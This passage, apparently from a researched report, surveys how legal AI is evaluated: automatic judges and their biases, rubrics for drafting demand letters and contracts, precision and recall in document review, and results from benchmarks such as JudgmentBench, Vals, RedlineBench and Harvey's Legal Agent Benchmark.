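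Breaking an answer into small claims may help both machines and people evaluate it. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) interviewed four lawyers about how they check answers and designed an automatic judge that works similarly. It splits an answer about a contract into separate points, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists any important points that are missing. In one example about payment terms, an answer made two correct points and one irrelevant point, and left out one important point. Precision is the number of correct points divided by the total of correct and irrelevant points, and recall is the number of correct points divided by the total of correct and missing points, so both were 2/3.

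The judge's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.70 with lawyers' scores on questions from LegalBench's contracts, but only 0.26 on questions from the company's own contracts. The LegalBench set included 20 wrong or partly wrong answers written by the researchers, which may have been easier to detect than a model's natural mistakes. For relevance, the correlations were 0.35 on LegalBench and 0.37 on the company's contracts. Ready-made judges did much worse, with correlations near zero. One of them still matched the lawyers' relevance score 45% of the time on LegalBench, because it gave almost every answer a nearly perfect score and about half of the answers deserved one.

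An automatic judge can look accurate even if it detects few errors. If one answer in ten cites a nonexistent case, a judge that never detects these citations will still agree with the experts on 90% of the verdicts. Evaluators should separately test how many disqualifying errors the judge detects, using a set of answers that contains many of them.

Splitting answers into points also helped human assessors. When two lawyers judged the same 150 answers, their agreement on correctness rose from 77% with a five-point scale to 88% with each point judged separately. Agreement on relevance hardly changed, from 53% to 54%. Separate points make facts easier to check, but lawyers can still disagree about which facts the client needs.

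The results were less encouraging when the task was to write a judgment. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik take the exam for Poland's board of appeal in public procurement. The models did reasonably well on the multiple-choice test, but the official committee passed none of their written judgments. The automatic judges often disagreed with the committee. This was a single exam with models from 2025, so it doesn't show how well today's automatic judges would do. But Karp and colleagues also point out that, whatever the model, an automatic judge that is right on average may still be wrong about the particular document somebody wants to use.

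### Known biases

Karp and colleagues describe several biases that earlier research found in automatic judges. The judges favor long answers, and their judgments change with the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions. Some also prefer text by language models to text by people, which matters in any comparison with lawyers. Better models don't reliably remove these biases.

The effect of answer order is the easiest to control. The evaluator runs each comparison twice with the answers swapped, and counts a win only if the same answer wins both times. The effect of length is harder to control. In *JudgmentBench*, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher-level answer in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored 99%, so the result could reflect skill or a bias toward longer answers. All eight automatic judges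 in the study recovered the intended quality ranking better through comparisons than through rubrics.

Length can also lower a score. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, average positive points rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones. But the average penalty also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the excellent answers had the lowest total. Penalties probably rose because longer answers gave the judge more to object to. Reporting rewards and penalties separately would reveal this pattern.

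A judge may also favor its own answers or those of related models. To avoid this, Enguehard and colleagues used one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the answers and another to judge them, but the two are so similar that this offers little protection. In *PLawBench*, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview judged its own answers and came first at drafting complaints. That ranking may be correct, but a judge from another company would have settled the doubt. Evaluators can use judges from two or three companies and send answers to an expert when the judges disagree.

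### Choosing a method for each task type

*JudgmentBench* can't show which method suits each of the five task types, because its sample contains only four tasks labeled as drafting, one as document review and one as case law research. Evaluators therefore have to choose a method based mainly on how much of a good answer an expert can list in advance.

A checklist is enough for most precedent searches. The assessor can check whether each case exists, which court decided it, what it held and whether the binding decisions come first. A paired comparison would add little and might reward the longer list. An automatic judge with access to a database can do much of the checking.

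Document review also suits a checklist, since experts can list the serious problems in a lease before they see any answers. The assessor must accept valid problems that the experts missed and count false alarms. Paired comparison is useful mainly when two reviews find the same problems but one makes it clearer which to deal with first.

For drafting, lawyers' preferences between paired documents measure overall quality better than rubric scores do, because lawyers can recognize a persuasive letter more easily than they can list everything that makes it persuasive. A short pass-or-fail check should come first, so that a well-written letter with an invented penalty can't win. Human experts should make the final comparisons, at least until an automatic judge has matched them on the same kind of document.

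Explanations and maps of the case law need both a checklist and paired comparisons. Lawyers use the checklist to assess an explanation, and lay readers compare versions for clarity, but a version that gets the law wrong shouldn't pass because readers found it clearer. For a map, the checklist covers whether it includes the main lines of cases and places each decision correctly. Lawyers who know the field can then compare how well two accurate maps explain the disagreement between the courts.

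## Drafting legal documents

In a drafting task, the model writes a document that someone will sign, send or file, such as a tenant's demand letter, a lease, a liability clause for a software contract or a complaint to a court. Finding faults in a lease that somebody else wrote is document review, even if the lawyer then rewrites the bad clauses.

The model should respond with the complete document, following the conventions of its genre. A letter needs a date, addresses and a place to sign, and a contract must define its terms and use them consistently. The document should contain no remarks to the user, so a warning that courts disagree about late lists belongs in a separate note.

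A well-written answer can be the wrong kind of document, such as a memo on the tenant's rights when the user asked for a letter. *Thomson* includes 100 drafting requests to which this applies. An automatic judge scores each answer against a rubric and also checks the type of document, so a good memo can't earn a high score when the request was for a letter.

Six criteria cover most drafting tasks:

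- Faithfulness: the document follows the instructions and sticks to the facts in the case file.
- Legal effect: it does its legal job. A demand letter, for example, must demand a definite sum by a definite date.
- Completeness: it contains every term its purpose requires, including exceptions and notice periods.
- Internal consistency: names, amounts, defined terms and cross-references agree.
- Protection of the client: it doesn't concede, give up or threaten anything that could hurt the person who signs it.
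- Editing needed: the user has little left to do before using it.

These criteria need adjusting for some documents. A judge drafting a judgment has no client, for instance, so the assessor should look for fair treatment of both sides instead.

### Why one reference text is not enough

In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, a contracts teacher says that students who have just finished the course probably couldn't say what a good contract is. One reason is that academics disagree about which risks a contract should address and who should bear them. A landlord's lawyer and a tenant's lawyer would write opposite repainting clauses, and each could serve the lawyer's client well. Grading both clauses against one reference text would penalize at least one for differing from it.

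Routine drafting is easier to evaluate. LegalBenchmarks.ai, a project that tests AI on legal tasks, distinguishes standard clauses, templates adapted to new facts, and custom clauses for unusual deals. Accepted wording is a reasonable guide to a standard clause, but a custom clause may have no precedent. HumanSignal, whose software the project used, points out in *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark* that a clause can be legally correct but commercially useless. For example, a supply contract that either side can end on a day's notice may be valid but useless to a buyer about to build a factory that depends on the supply.

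Assessors therefore need a list of what any good draft must do, and enough expertise to recognize different ways of doing it.

### Two letters to the landlord

Suppose that, according to the case file, the tenant wants the $1,800 by check within 14 days, will send the letter without consulting a lawyer, and once spilled coffee on the carpet.

Letter A is a polished page that gives the correct dates, relies on the 30-day limit, and argues that faded paint is ordinary wear whatever the lease says about repainting. It ends with an apology for the coffee stain. Letter B is five blunt sentences demanding the same sum by the same date because the list was late. It doesn't mention the paint or the stain, and it leaves the landlord's address blank.

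| Criterion | Points | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: correct facts, sum and method of payment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Legal effect: demands payment by a set date because the list was late | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Completeness: answers the repainting charge and the lease clause | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Consistency: the same dates and amounts throughout | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Protection: admits nothing that helps the landlord | 4 | 0 | 4 |
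| Editing: no blanks or remarks to the user | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 14 |

Letter A ranks higher, which is the right result if a lawyer will revise the draft, because deleting one sentence fixes it, while Letter B needs a new paragraph. But this tenant has no lawyer, so Letter B is safer to send. Its blank address is easy to notice, but the tenant may think the apology in Letter A is only good manners, and the landlord could use it to defend the carpet charge. When the user is a layperson, a rubric should give more weight to faults the user is unlikely to notice.

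Protecting the client doesn't justify lying. Letter B can leave out the spill, but a letter that denied it would deserve to fail.

### Scoring a draft by its worst defect

A polished draft can also fail because of what it omits. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a clause that limits a supplier's liability to the fees paid. The clause looks normal but lacks the exceptions a business customer would expect for fraud, breach of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. Their absence may make the clause harder to enforce.

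Averaging scores can hide such a gap, so Narayanan and Singh score a clause by its worst defect. They rate it on nine dimensions, such as legal soundness, completeness and allocation of risk. Each rating $s_d$ runs from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or very likely to end in litigation), and the final score for clause *x* is the highest of the nine:

$$R(x) = \max_d s_d(x)$$

If an expert rated the apology in Letter A as a 4 and the missing argument in Letter B as a 3, this rule would rank Letter B above Letter A.

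Narayanan and Singh had four small models write 22 types of clause for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments. Of almost 8,900 clauses, 23.9% were ready to use and 16.8% were generally safe. Another 36.3% were ambiguous or risky, and 22.9% were problematic or possibly unenforceable. Only seven received the worst rating. Consumer contracts had the highest share of problematic clauses (27.2%), often because the clauses put too much risk on the consumer. GPT-5.4 Nano did best, with 42.6% of its clauses ready to use. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote fluently, but only 9.3% of its clauses were ready to use.

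These figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because each request targeted one of 34 known ways to fail. The worst-defect rule is also sensitive to judging errors. If a judge wrongly rated a sound clause as problematic 3% of the time on each of nine dimensions, and these errors were independent, 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%, of sound clauses would fail. A panel of three language models rated the clauses, and humans reviewed only about a tenth of them, so judging errors could account for a good part of the 22.9%. Evaluators who use this rule should have an expert confirm the defect that decides the score.

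### Contract drafts by lawyers and AI tools

LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LegalBenchmarks.ai tested 13 AI tools on 30 real-world contract drafting tasks and compared them with lawyers. A draft counted as reliable if it followed the instructions, stated the facts correctly and applied the right legal principles. The lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer reached 70%, and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%.

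The best tool produced reliable drafts on 22 of the 30 tasks, and the best lawyer on 21. As the best of 13 tools, it probably also had some luck. The human average may not represent lawyers well, because the study assessed 450 drafts, or 15 per task, which leaves room for only about two human drafts on each. The results suggest that the best tools of 2025 were roughly as reliable as these lawyers on these tasks.

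Assessors also rated each draft's usefulness, based on its length, its clarity and how much editing it would save. Specialized legal tools averaged 7.27 out of 9 and general-purpose tools 7.24. Reliability was also almost equal, at 57.6% for the specialized tools and 58.3% for the general-purpose ones.

The most striking difference was in warnings. On tasks with a high risk that the contract would be unenforceable or break a regulation, 83% of drafts from legal tools and 55% of those from general tools came with an explicit warning, compared with none of the lawyers' drafts. HumanSignal concludes that the lawyers missed the risks, but a lawyer asked for a clause may write only the clause and mention the risks to the client later. Asking both the lawyers and the tools for a draft and a separate cover note would show which explanation is right.

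Two automatic judges evaluated the drafts, and lawyers decided where the judges disagreed. If both judges overlooked the same missing exception, the draft would pass unless a lawyer happened to check it.

### Writing a missing argument and noticing that it is missing

A brief is a lawyer's written argument to a court. In briefs to the US Supreme Court, each section heading states a step in the argument, so the table of contents outlines the case. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) used this structure to test two drafting skills. In one task, a model read a section and wrote its heading. In the other, it restored a heading that the researchers had removed from the table of contents.

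An automatic judge rated the headings from 1 to 5, using guides to legal writing. Given a few examples, GPT-4o averaged 4.3 on both tasks. The lawyers' headings averaged 4.0 and 3.9, even after the researchers had dropped the weakest. On briefs published after the models' training, which they couldn't have memorized, GPT-4o's section headings still averaged 4.3, compared with 3.5 for the lawyers'. If the researchers had used the lawyers' headings as the reference standard, they would have penalized many of the improvements.

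The judge's reliability is less clear. Woo and colleagues first compared it with human experts, but the experts often disagreed with each other, and some gave reasons so generic that the researchers suspected them of using AI. One of the researchers then rated the fairness of every assessment, with the order shuffled and the explanations reworded. On section headings, the automatic judge averaged 4.6 out of 5, while the human experts averaged between 2.4 and 4.2. These ratings support the judge, but they reflect only one researcher's opinion.

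Models did much worse when nobody told them where the gap was. Llama 3.1 70B identified the correct level of the missing heading in 86 of 100 tables of contents, but the correct position in only 18. Even in those 18, its headings averaged 2.8. The test may be too strict, because a model could suggest a sensible heading somewhere else, and Llama 3.1 70B is now old. Still, the result suggests that writing a good argument on request is a different skill from noticing that a brief needs one. A lawyer can often notice the missing argument, but the tenant probably can't.

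### Exams that require a whole document

OAB-Bench tests longer pieces of writing with 105 questions from the written half of Brazil's bar exam, which combines essays with legal documents. It scores answers using the official marking guides. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 9.05 out of 10 for Gemini 3 Pro and 8.73 for GPT-5.2. On Magis-Bench, a similar test for future judges, their best scores were 7.79 and 6.99.

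*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 74 questions from eight exams for judges, 16 of which ask for a complete civil or criminal judgment. In one of these, the government is suing a company for unpaid payroll contributions, and the candidate must decide every disputed point without inventing any facts. The 23 models averaged 4.68 out of 10 on essay questions, 4.39 on criminal judgments and 3.89 on civil judgments. A complete judgment therefore seems harder than an essay, although the questions also covered different areas of law.

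The scores depend heavily on how the answers are marked. Pires and colleagues report 6.97 for Gemini 3 Pro, the best result in their study, but this is the average from four automatic judges, whose marks ranged from 6.45 to 7.43. The judges agreed almost perfectly on the ranking of the models. They also gave nearly full marks to answers that GPT-5.2 wrote using the official marking guide, so they can recognize an answer that covers the guide's points, but they could still miss a legal error that isn't in the guide.

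### Drafts for people without a lawyer

The harshest assessments come from lawyers who evaluated help for the public. In most US states, only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to another person's situation or draft legal documents for them. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) built a test, UPLBench, from 65 court cases about people suspected of breaking this rule against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). In each test conversation, a user describes the legal problem from one of the cases and makes three requests for the kind of help at issue, such as drafting a document.

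Across 23 models, 58.4% of responses contained help that the courts reserve for lawyers. An excellent court document would count against a model as much as a terrible one, because this figure measures only whether the model gave such help. To assess quality, Escher and colleagues asked four attorneys to each review ten conversations about immigration, foreclosure or personal injury.

The attorneys found serious faults. In car accident cases, some models never asked about neurological injuries, which clients often fail to mention because they focus on broken bones. Some models recommended opening demands that were too low. One response included a threat to complain to the state insurance department, which an attorney said might count as extortion. In immigration cases, models listed too few documents for a complete application, so the authorities might reject it. When homeowners asked how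 to stop a foreclosure sale, models suggested bankruptcy without asking whether the homeowner could afford the house or would do better to sell it.

A letter can follow every instruction and still contain faults like these. If the client doesn't mention a head injury, a draft that is faithful to the client's account will omit it too, which is another reason to give models credit for asking about missing facts.

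The review can't show how common such faults are. It covered only 40 conversations, with models ranging from a small one released in 2023 to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The attorneys had read the court cases and could see the researchers' labels, and they had no drafts by human lawyers for comparison.

### How the verdicts can differ so much

The best contract tool was slightly more reliable than the best lawyer, but more than a quarter of its drafts still failed. Such a tool can save time for a lawyer who checks every draft, but signing its drafts unchecked carries considerable risk.

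The studies also gave models different starting material. In the contract study, experts wrote the tasks and added context where necessary, and *BRIEFME* gave models a finished section or outline. In UPLBench, the user was a layperson who might not know which facts mattered. A model that is very good at turning instructions into a clause could still be bad at working out what the instructions should have been.

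The assessment also depends on the standard used. An automatic judge looking for clear and persuasive writing would probably like Letter A. A lawyer who wants a first draft to revise might also prefer it, as might the lawyers in a paired comparison like the one in *JudgmentBench*. The worst-defect rule would penalize the apology, and an attorney thinking about what could happen to the tenant would object to it for the same reason. These assessors could all be right, because they are answering different questions about the letter.

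### Drafting by the models of late 2026

The best recent evidence comes from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, although it covers more than drafting. Vals AI uses this benchmark for its ranking of complete legal work. The public tasks, hosted on Harbor, include drafting a trade compliance policy and checking a merger agreement for problems. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes the 500 tasks on drafting, reviewing and negotiating contracts that Harvey added in June 2026.

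Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has 120 private tasks and gives no credit for work containing invented material that would mislead a reader on an important point. The leader, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, met 94.4% of the criteria but produced fully correct work on only 20.8% of tasks. According to LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the first version of the benchmark had over 1,200 tasks and 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. If the private tasks are similar, the leading system misses three or four criteria in a typical task.

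Checking for inventions has a large effect on the scores. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than the leader, but it averaged 1.68 serious inventions per task, compared with 0.03 for Astra for Law, and scored 8.9%. Vals AI scores its version of the benchmark on the criteria alone. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks twelfth there but second at Artificial Analysis. The two organizations also use different judges and software, so the check for inventions may explain only part of the difference in rank.

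Language models did the grading in both cases. Few expert judgments of how well the newest models draft have been published. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a review in which experienced attorneys assessed Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks, but Alexander works for the company that sells it.

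## Reviewing documents

In a review task, the user already has a document and wants to know what in it matters. The tenant's lawyer, for example, has the lease and the landlord's list of deductions. Lawyers use the word "review" for at least five kinds of work on such papers:

- Extraction: copying out particular facts or clauses, such as the amount of the deposit or the clause on repainting.
- Issue spotting: finding the terms and charges that could hurt the client, without a list of what to look for.
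- Checking against a policy: comparing the document with the client's written requirements, which lawyers call a playbook. A housing charity might require every lease to let the tenant leave on two months' notice.
- Redlining: editing the document itself, with every insertion and deletion visible, so that the other side can accept or reject each change.
- Summary: telling the user in fewer words what the document provides.

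Evaluators should score extraction and policy checks separately from issue spotting and redlining, which require the model to decide what matters without being told what to look for.

### What a useful review contains

The best response to an issue-spotting request is a list of findings, with the most serious first. Each finding points to a passage, explains the problem and proposes a fix. The review for the tenant's lawyer could begin like this:

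| Passage | Problem | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| List of deductions, date | The landlord sent it after 41 days, and the statute allows 30 | Argue that the landlord can't deduct anything, after checking how courts have ruled |
| Lease, repainting clause | It charges the tenant whatever the condition of the walls, but the statute bars deductions for ordinary wear | Dispute the repainting charge |
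| List of deductions, carpet | A stain may be real damage, which the landlord can deduct | Ask for proof of the cost |

A good list covers the serious issues with few false alarms, ranks its findings sensibly, and proposes fixes the client could use. It also quotes exactly, because the lawyer will check each finding against the document.

Some findings have no passage to quote because they concern something missing from the documents. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) gives the example of a company for sale whose files contain no proof that it owns or leases certain key offices. In such cases, the review should state what is missing and where the model looked.

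Negotiations need more than one document. In a task that Grupen and colleagues describe, the other side has returned a services contract with new demands, including a right to end the contract after one month of poor service. The model must produce a redline for the other side and an internal list of which points are closed, which are open and which need a decision from someone more senior. An assessor should check that nothing from the internal list appears in the redline, where it could reveal how far the client is willing to go.

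### When experts can agree on the answer

Of the five task types, document review comes closest to having a right answer, because experts can often agree on what is wrong with a document.

Some problems are errors from anyone's point of view. *ContractScrub* tests models on the last check before signing, when lawyers look for mistakes such as undefined terms and references to the wrong party. As *Thomson* explains, the contract's own conventions determine what counts as an error here, so assessors don't need to consult outside law. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) covers contradictions within a contract and clauses that conflict with a statute or a controlling case. Experts can usually agree on conflicts with the law too, once the case file gives the jurisdiction and the date.

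Other clauses are a problem for only one side. The repainting clause hurts the tenant and protects the landlord, whose lawyer might object only that a court may refuse to enforce such a broad clause. How serious a problem is can also depend on the client's plans. Pereyra points out that a clause triggered by a change in a company's ownership could stop one acquisition but only inconvenience the buyer in another. The case file therefore has to identify the client and their aims, and the experts need a separate reference list for each side.

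### Precision, recall and F1

Once the experts have listed the problems, an evaluator can count how many of them a model finds. Precision is the share of flagged passages that are real problems, and recall is the share of real problems that the model flags. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

Suppose a lease has 8 real problems. The model flags 10 passages, and 6 of them are real problems:

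$$P = \frac{6}{10} = 60\% \qquad R = \frac{6}{8} = 75\%$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

If the two missed problems are minor, the lawyer has a usable review with four false alarms to discard. But if one of them is the repainting clause, and it is the only serious problem in the lease, the review has failed at its main job even though all three scores are the same.

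Weights can correct for this. If the repainting clause counts for 10 points and each of the other seven problems for 1, the lease's problems total 17 points. The model found six minor problems, worth 6 points, so its weighted recall is 35%. A second model that also flags 10 passages, but finds only the repainting clause and three minor problems, has a lower F1 (0.44) and a weighted recall of 76%. The tenant's lawyer would be better off with the second model. Since any choice of weights is partly arbitrary, evaluators should also report how often each system misses a serious problem.

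Problems that the experts missed also change the scores. If two of the first model's four false alarms turn out to be real problems, the lease has 10 problems and the model found 8, so precision and recall both become 80%.

For a lawyer, recall usually matters more than precision. A lawyer can dismiss a false alarm after reading the clause, but may never notice a problem that the review leaves out. False alarms are more harmful to a tenant without a lawyer, who might start a quarrel over a normal clause.

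### Early results from ten contracts

*Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of language models with human reviewers, used ten real procurement contracts from the United States and New Zealand. Each reviewer received some background on the deal and checked the contract against a playbook, representing the supplier in half the contracts and the buyer in the other half. The reference standard was the majority view of a group of senior lawyers. The table shows how well junior lawyers, outsourced reviewers and some of the models determined whether the contracts met the playbook's standards.

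| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced reviewers | 93.3% | 82.3% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 83.5% | 91.0% | 0.87 |
| Junior lawyers | 87.6% | 84.5% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 32k (an earlier version) | 95.8% | 72.3% | 0.82 |
| Claude 2.0 | 74.3% | 90.7% | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.1% | 86.4% | 0.66 |

GPT-4 32k and Claude 2.0 have the same F1 score but very different strengths. For every 100 real issues, GPT-4 32k would miss about 28 and raise about 3 false alarms, while Claude 2.0 would miss about 9 and raise about 31 false alarms.

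Reviewers also had to identify the passages that supported their verdicts, and most did worse at this. The outsourced reviewers' F1 fell to 0.77 and the junior lawyers' to 0.67. The newer GPT-4 scored 0.69. A correct verdict with the wrong passage is less useful, because the lawyer still has to search the contract.

Martin and colleagues concluded that models matched junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers in accuracy, at a cost up to 99.97% lower. That saving applies to the cheapest models, which cost 2 cents a contract. The GPT-4 version that matched the human reviewers cost 25 cents, 99.7% less than the $74 for a junior lawyer.

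The claim about accuracy is weaker. Ten contracts are too few to separate scores of 0.86 and 0.87, and the senior lawyers agreed with each other less (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement) than the junior lawyers did (0.77). The outsourced reviewers agreed perfectly, so they may have worked together or followed the same detailed instructions. All the researchers worked for Onit, a legal software company.

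### The Vals report of February 2025

The first Vals Legal AI Report, published in February 2025, covered more kinds of work. According to LawNext, a group of law firms contributed over 500 samples across seven tasks, an average of about 70 per task. Vals AI tested four commercial tools and compared them with lawyers who received the tasks as ordinary client requests and didn't know they were in a study. Its software scored every response against a reference answer, with the source of the response hidden.

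Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* quotes the report's summary, which gives these results:

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Data extraction | 71.1% | Higher (Harvey) |
| Summarizing documents | Lower | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analyzing transcripts | Lower | Higher (Harvey) |
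| Building a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Redlining | 79.7% | Lower (Harvey) |
| Research in company filings (EDGAR) | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

Vendors chose which tasks to enter, and only one entered the legal research task, which isn't document review. Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report covers legal research separately.

Redlining was the only kind of document review in which the lawyers beat every tool. It requires the reviewer to decide which clauses to change and how much to ask for, whereas the tools did best at answering a specific question about a document. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* similarly reports that the tools did better than the lawyers in easy cases and worse in complex ones. In Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking*, Vals AI co-founder Rayan Krishnan said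 he wouldn't want his own lawyer to use such a tool for redlining "out of the box".

The scoring method probably affected some of these results. CoCounsel averaged 79.5% across extraction, questions, summaries and chronologies, more than 10 points above the lawyers' average. Given the lawyers' scores on the other three tasks, they must have scored below 57% on summaries. Professional lawyers are unlikely to be that bad at summarizing. A short summary can lose points for leaving out details in the model answer, even if it is what a client wants. A single model answer is also a poor standard for judging redlining, as it is for drafting.

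### Contract review by the models of 2026

Models have improved greatly since then, but 2026 tests still suggest that they are better at responding to issues others have raised than at deciding which issues matter. Even checks with definite answers remain difficult for some models.

Small models that run on an organization's own computers are important for review because many documents are confidential. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, gave ten such models 123 contracts and asked whether each contract supported, contradicted or didn't mention each of 17 standard statements. The best model, Gemma-4 26B, was right 81.2% of the time. Its F1 was 0.81 for supported statements but only 0.44 for contradictions, which a reviewer checking a policy most needs to find. Contradictions were rare in these contracts, so a few mistakes have a large effect on that score.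 Most of the models, including Gemma-4 26B, assigned probabilities that didn't reliably indicate whether their answers were correct. A lawyer using one of these models therefore can't safely check only its low-probability answers.

Larger models also miss errors that a careful proofreader could find. In *ContractScrub*, only one frontier model had an average recall above 60%. This average weights every category of item equally, however rare, so it can differ from the share of all errors found. The result is still surprising, because the task requires no outside law and little commercial judgment. The task is probably hard because the model has to check every term and reference in a long contract, and an answer that skips a few can look just as complete.

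Spotting issues for a particular client also requires judgment. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) tested models on 93 clauses based on the Japanese government's model contracts. The models acted for a startup and had to list the risks, suggest points to negotiate and revise the clause. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of the points in the official commentary, and the smaller open models covered between 17% and 27%. For a clause on a trademark license, the commentary warned that misuse by the licensee would let anyone ask for the trademark's cancellation. Claude Opus 5.5 identified this risk, but Shin's own model missed it and produced a fluent list of general concerns, such as missing royalties.

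In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 97.8% on drafting whole contracts. The gap between its drafting and review scores exaggerates the difference in skill, because the drafting instructions listed the terms to include, while in review the model had to anticipate what the commentary would say. The review score also measures only recall, so a model could list 20 irrelevant risks without losing points. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the checklists from the commentary and graded all the answers, including its own.

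Shin also tried to improve the smaller model by training it on sound clauses with planted problems, such as unlimited liability for one side, but the model's review score didn't improve. Planting problems lets evaluators know exactly what a model should find, but a model that can detect them may still miss what an experienced lawyer would consider important.

RedlineBench, a test by the contract law firm Crosby and the data company micro1, covers negotiation. Attorneys negotiated three invented software deals over four rounds and wrote criteria based on their own edits. A panel of three language models then graded the tested models' redlines against these criteria.

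| Model | Overall | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 30.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.3% | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.4% | 17.9% | 58.8% |

All four models did worst in the first round, when they had a clean contract and had to choose what to change. The attorneys also agreed most about what mattered in this round, so differences in taste don't explain the low scores. The overall scores are harder to interpret, because micro1 doesn't report how well one attorney would do on another attorney's criteria.

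In later rounds, the models accepted too many of the other side's edits. They met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. All four models scored above 80% for helping to close the deal, largely because they accepted most of what the other side proposed. Reporting only that score would reward them for failing to protect the client.

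The models did 4 to 8 points worse when they represented the small software vendor than when they represented its large customer. The vendor's position was harder because it had less bargaining power and needed to close the deal without delay. The models also edited less precisely than the attorneys. The attorneys' average edit was 101 characters long, while the models' averages ranged from 318 to 518, often because the models replaced large parts of a paragraph. The other side then has to reread the whole passage to find what changed, so evaluations of redlining need a separate criterion for keeping edits small.

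Newer models have since replaced all four. The best recent figures come from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which mixes review with other legal work. In the November 2026 results from Vals AI, the five models that met the most criteria overall each met over 97% of the criteria on corporate mergers and acquisitions. Even the best model, however, failed most tasks across the whole test. Vals AI also found and fixed a fault in the grading software, which had been dropping tracked changes, so the automatic judges didn't receive a model's insertions and deletions. Other evaluators who use automatic judges for redlines should check for this fault.

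Reviewing a company before an acquisition is a much larger task. Pereyra describes a test with more than 3,500 documents about an invented security company. Some of the planted problems appear in a single contract, while others can be found only by reading several documents together. Pereyra reports no scores, but notes that current models tend to search for keywords and read selectively. This is efficient for answering a specific question, but a reviewer who doesn't yet know what the problems are can't know which keywords to search for.

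## Explaining a legal concept

An explanation of a legal concept is good if the reader can apply the concept to a case the explanation didn't mention. If the tenant in the deposit dispute asks what "ordinary wear" means, a good explanation should leave them able to judge the faded paint and also, say, a worn patch of carpet by the door or a cracked sink.

Explaining a legal concept does not include advising the tenant on what to do. Sehwag similarly distinguishes explaining a law from applying it to someone's circumstances, which requires knowing which facts matter and which are missing.

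The usual format is a paragraph or two of connected prose that gives the rule, the reason for it, an example and the rule's limits. The reason helps the reader apply the rule to new cases. For example, a tenant who knows that landlords can't charge for ordinary wear because rent already pays for an apartment's gradual aging can work out that a sink cracked by a dropped pan is different. Without the reason, the tenant would have to guess. Bullet points tend to drop words such as "because" and "unless", which show how the parts of an explanation are connected.

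### One concept for two readers

A penalty clause is a contract term that makes a party who breaks the contract pay far more than the breach costs the other side. For a first-year law student in the United States, an explanation could run like this:

> American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty clause, because contract damages are meant to compensate, not punish. They do enforce a liquidated damages clause, which sets a reasonable estimate of the loss in advance. Suppose a builder agrees to pay $1,000 for each day a hotel opens late. If the hotel expects to lose about that much a day, the clause is likely enforceable, but at $50,000 a day it probably wouldn't be. Courts differ on whether to judge the estimate only by what the parties expected when they signed or also by the actual loss.

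A tenant whose lease charges $500 when the rent is a day late needs something else:

> A court may refuse to enforce a $500 late fee if it is far more than the delay costs your landlord. Landlords can charge a late fee to recover their losses, but not to punish you. A $30 fee that covers a reminder and some paperwork would be easier to defend. You still owe the rent itself. There is no exact amount at which a fee becomes a penalty. Many states have their own limits on late fees, so it's a good idea to check your state's rule before you refuse to pay.

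The student needs to learn the term "liquidated damages" and how courts disagree, because an exam question may depend on either. The tenant needs neither, since $500 for one day looks excessive whichever view a court takes. But the explanation should tell the tenant that rent is still due. A law student would assume this, while the tenant might otherwise stop paying rent altogether.

### What assessors should check

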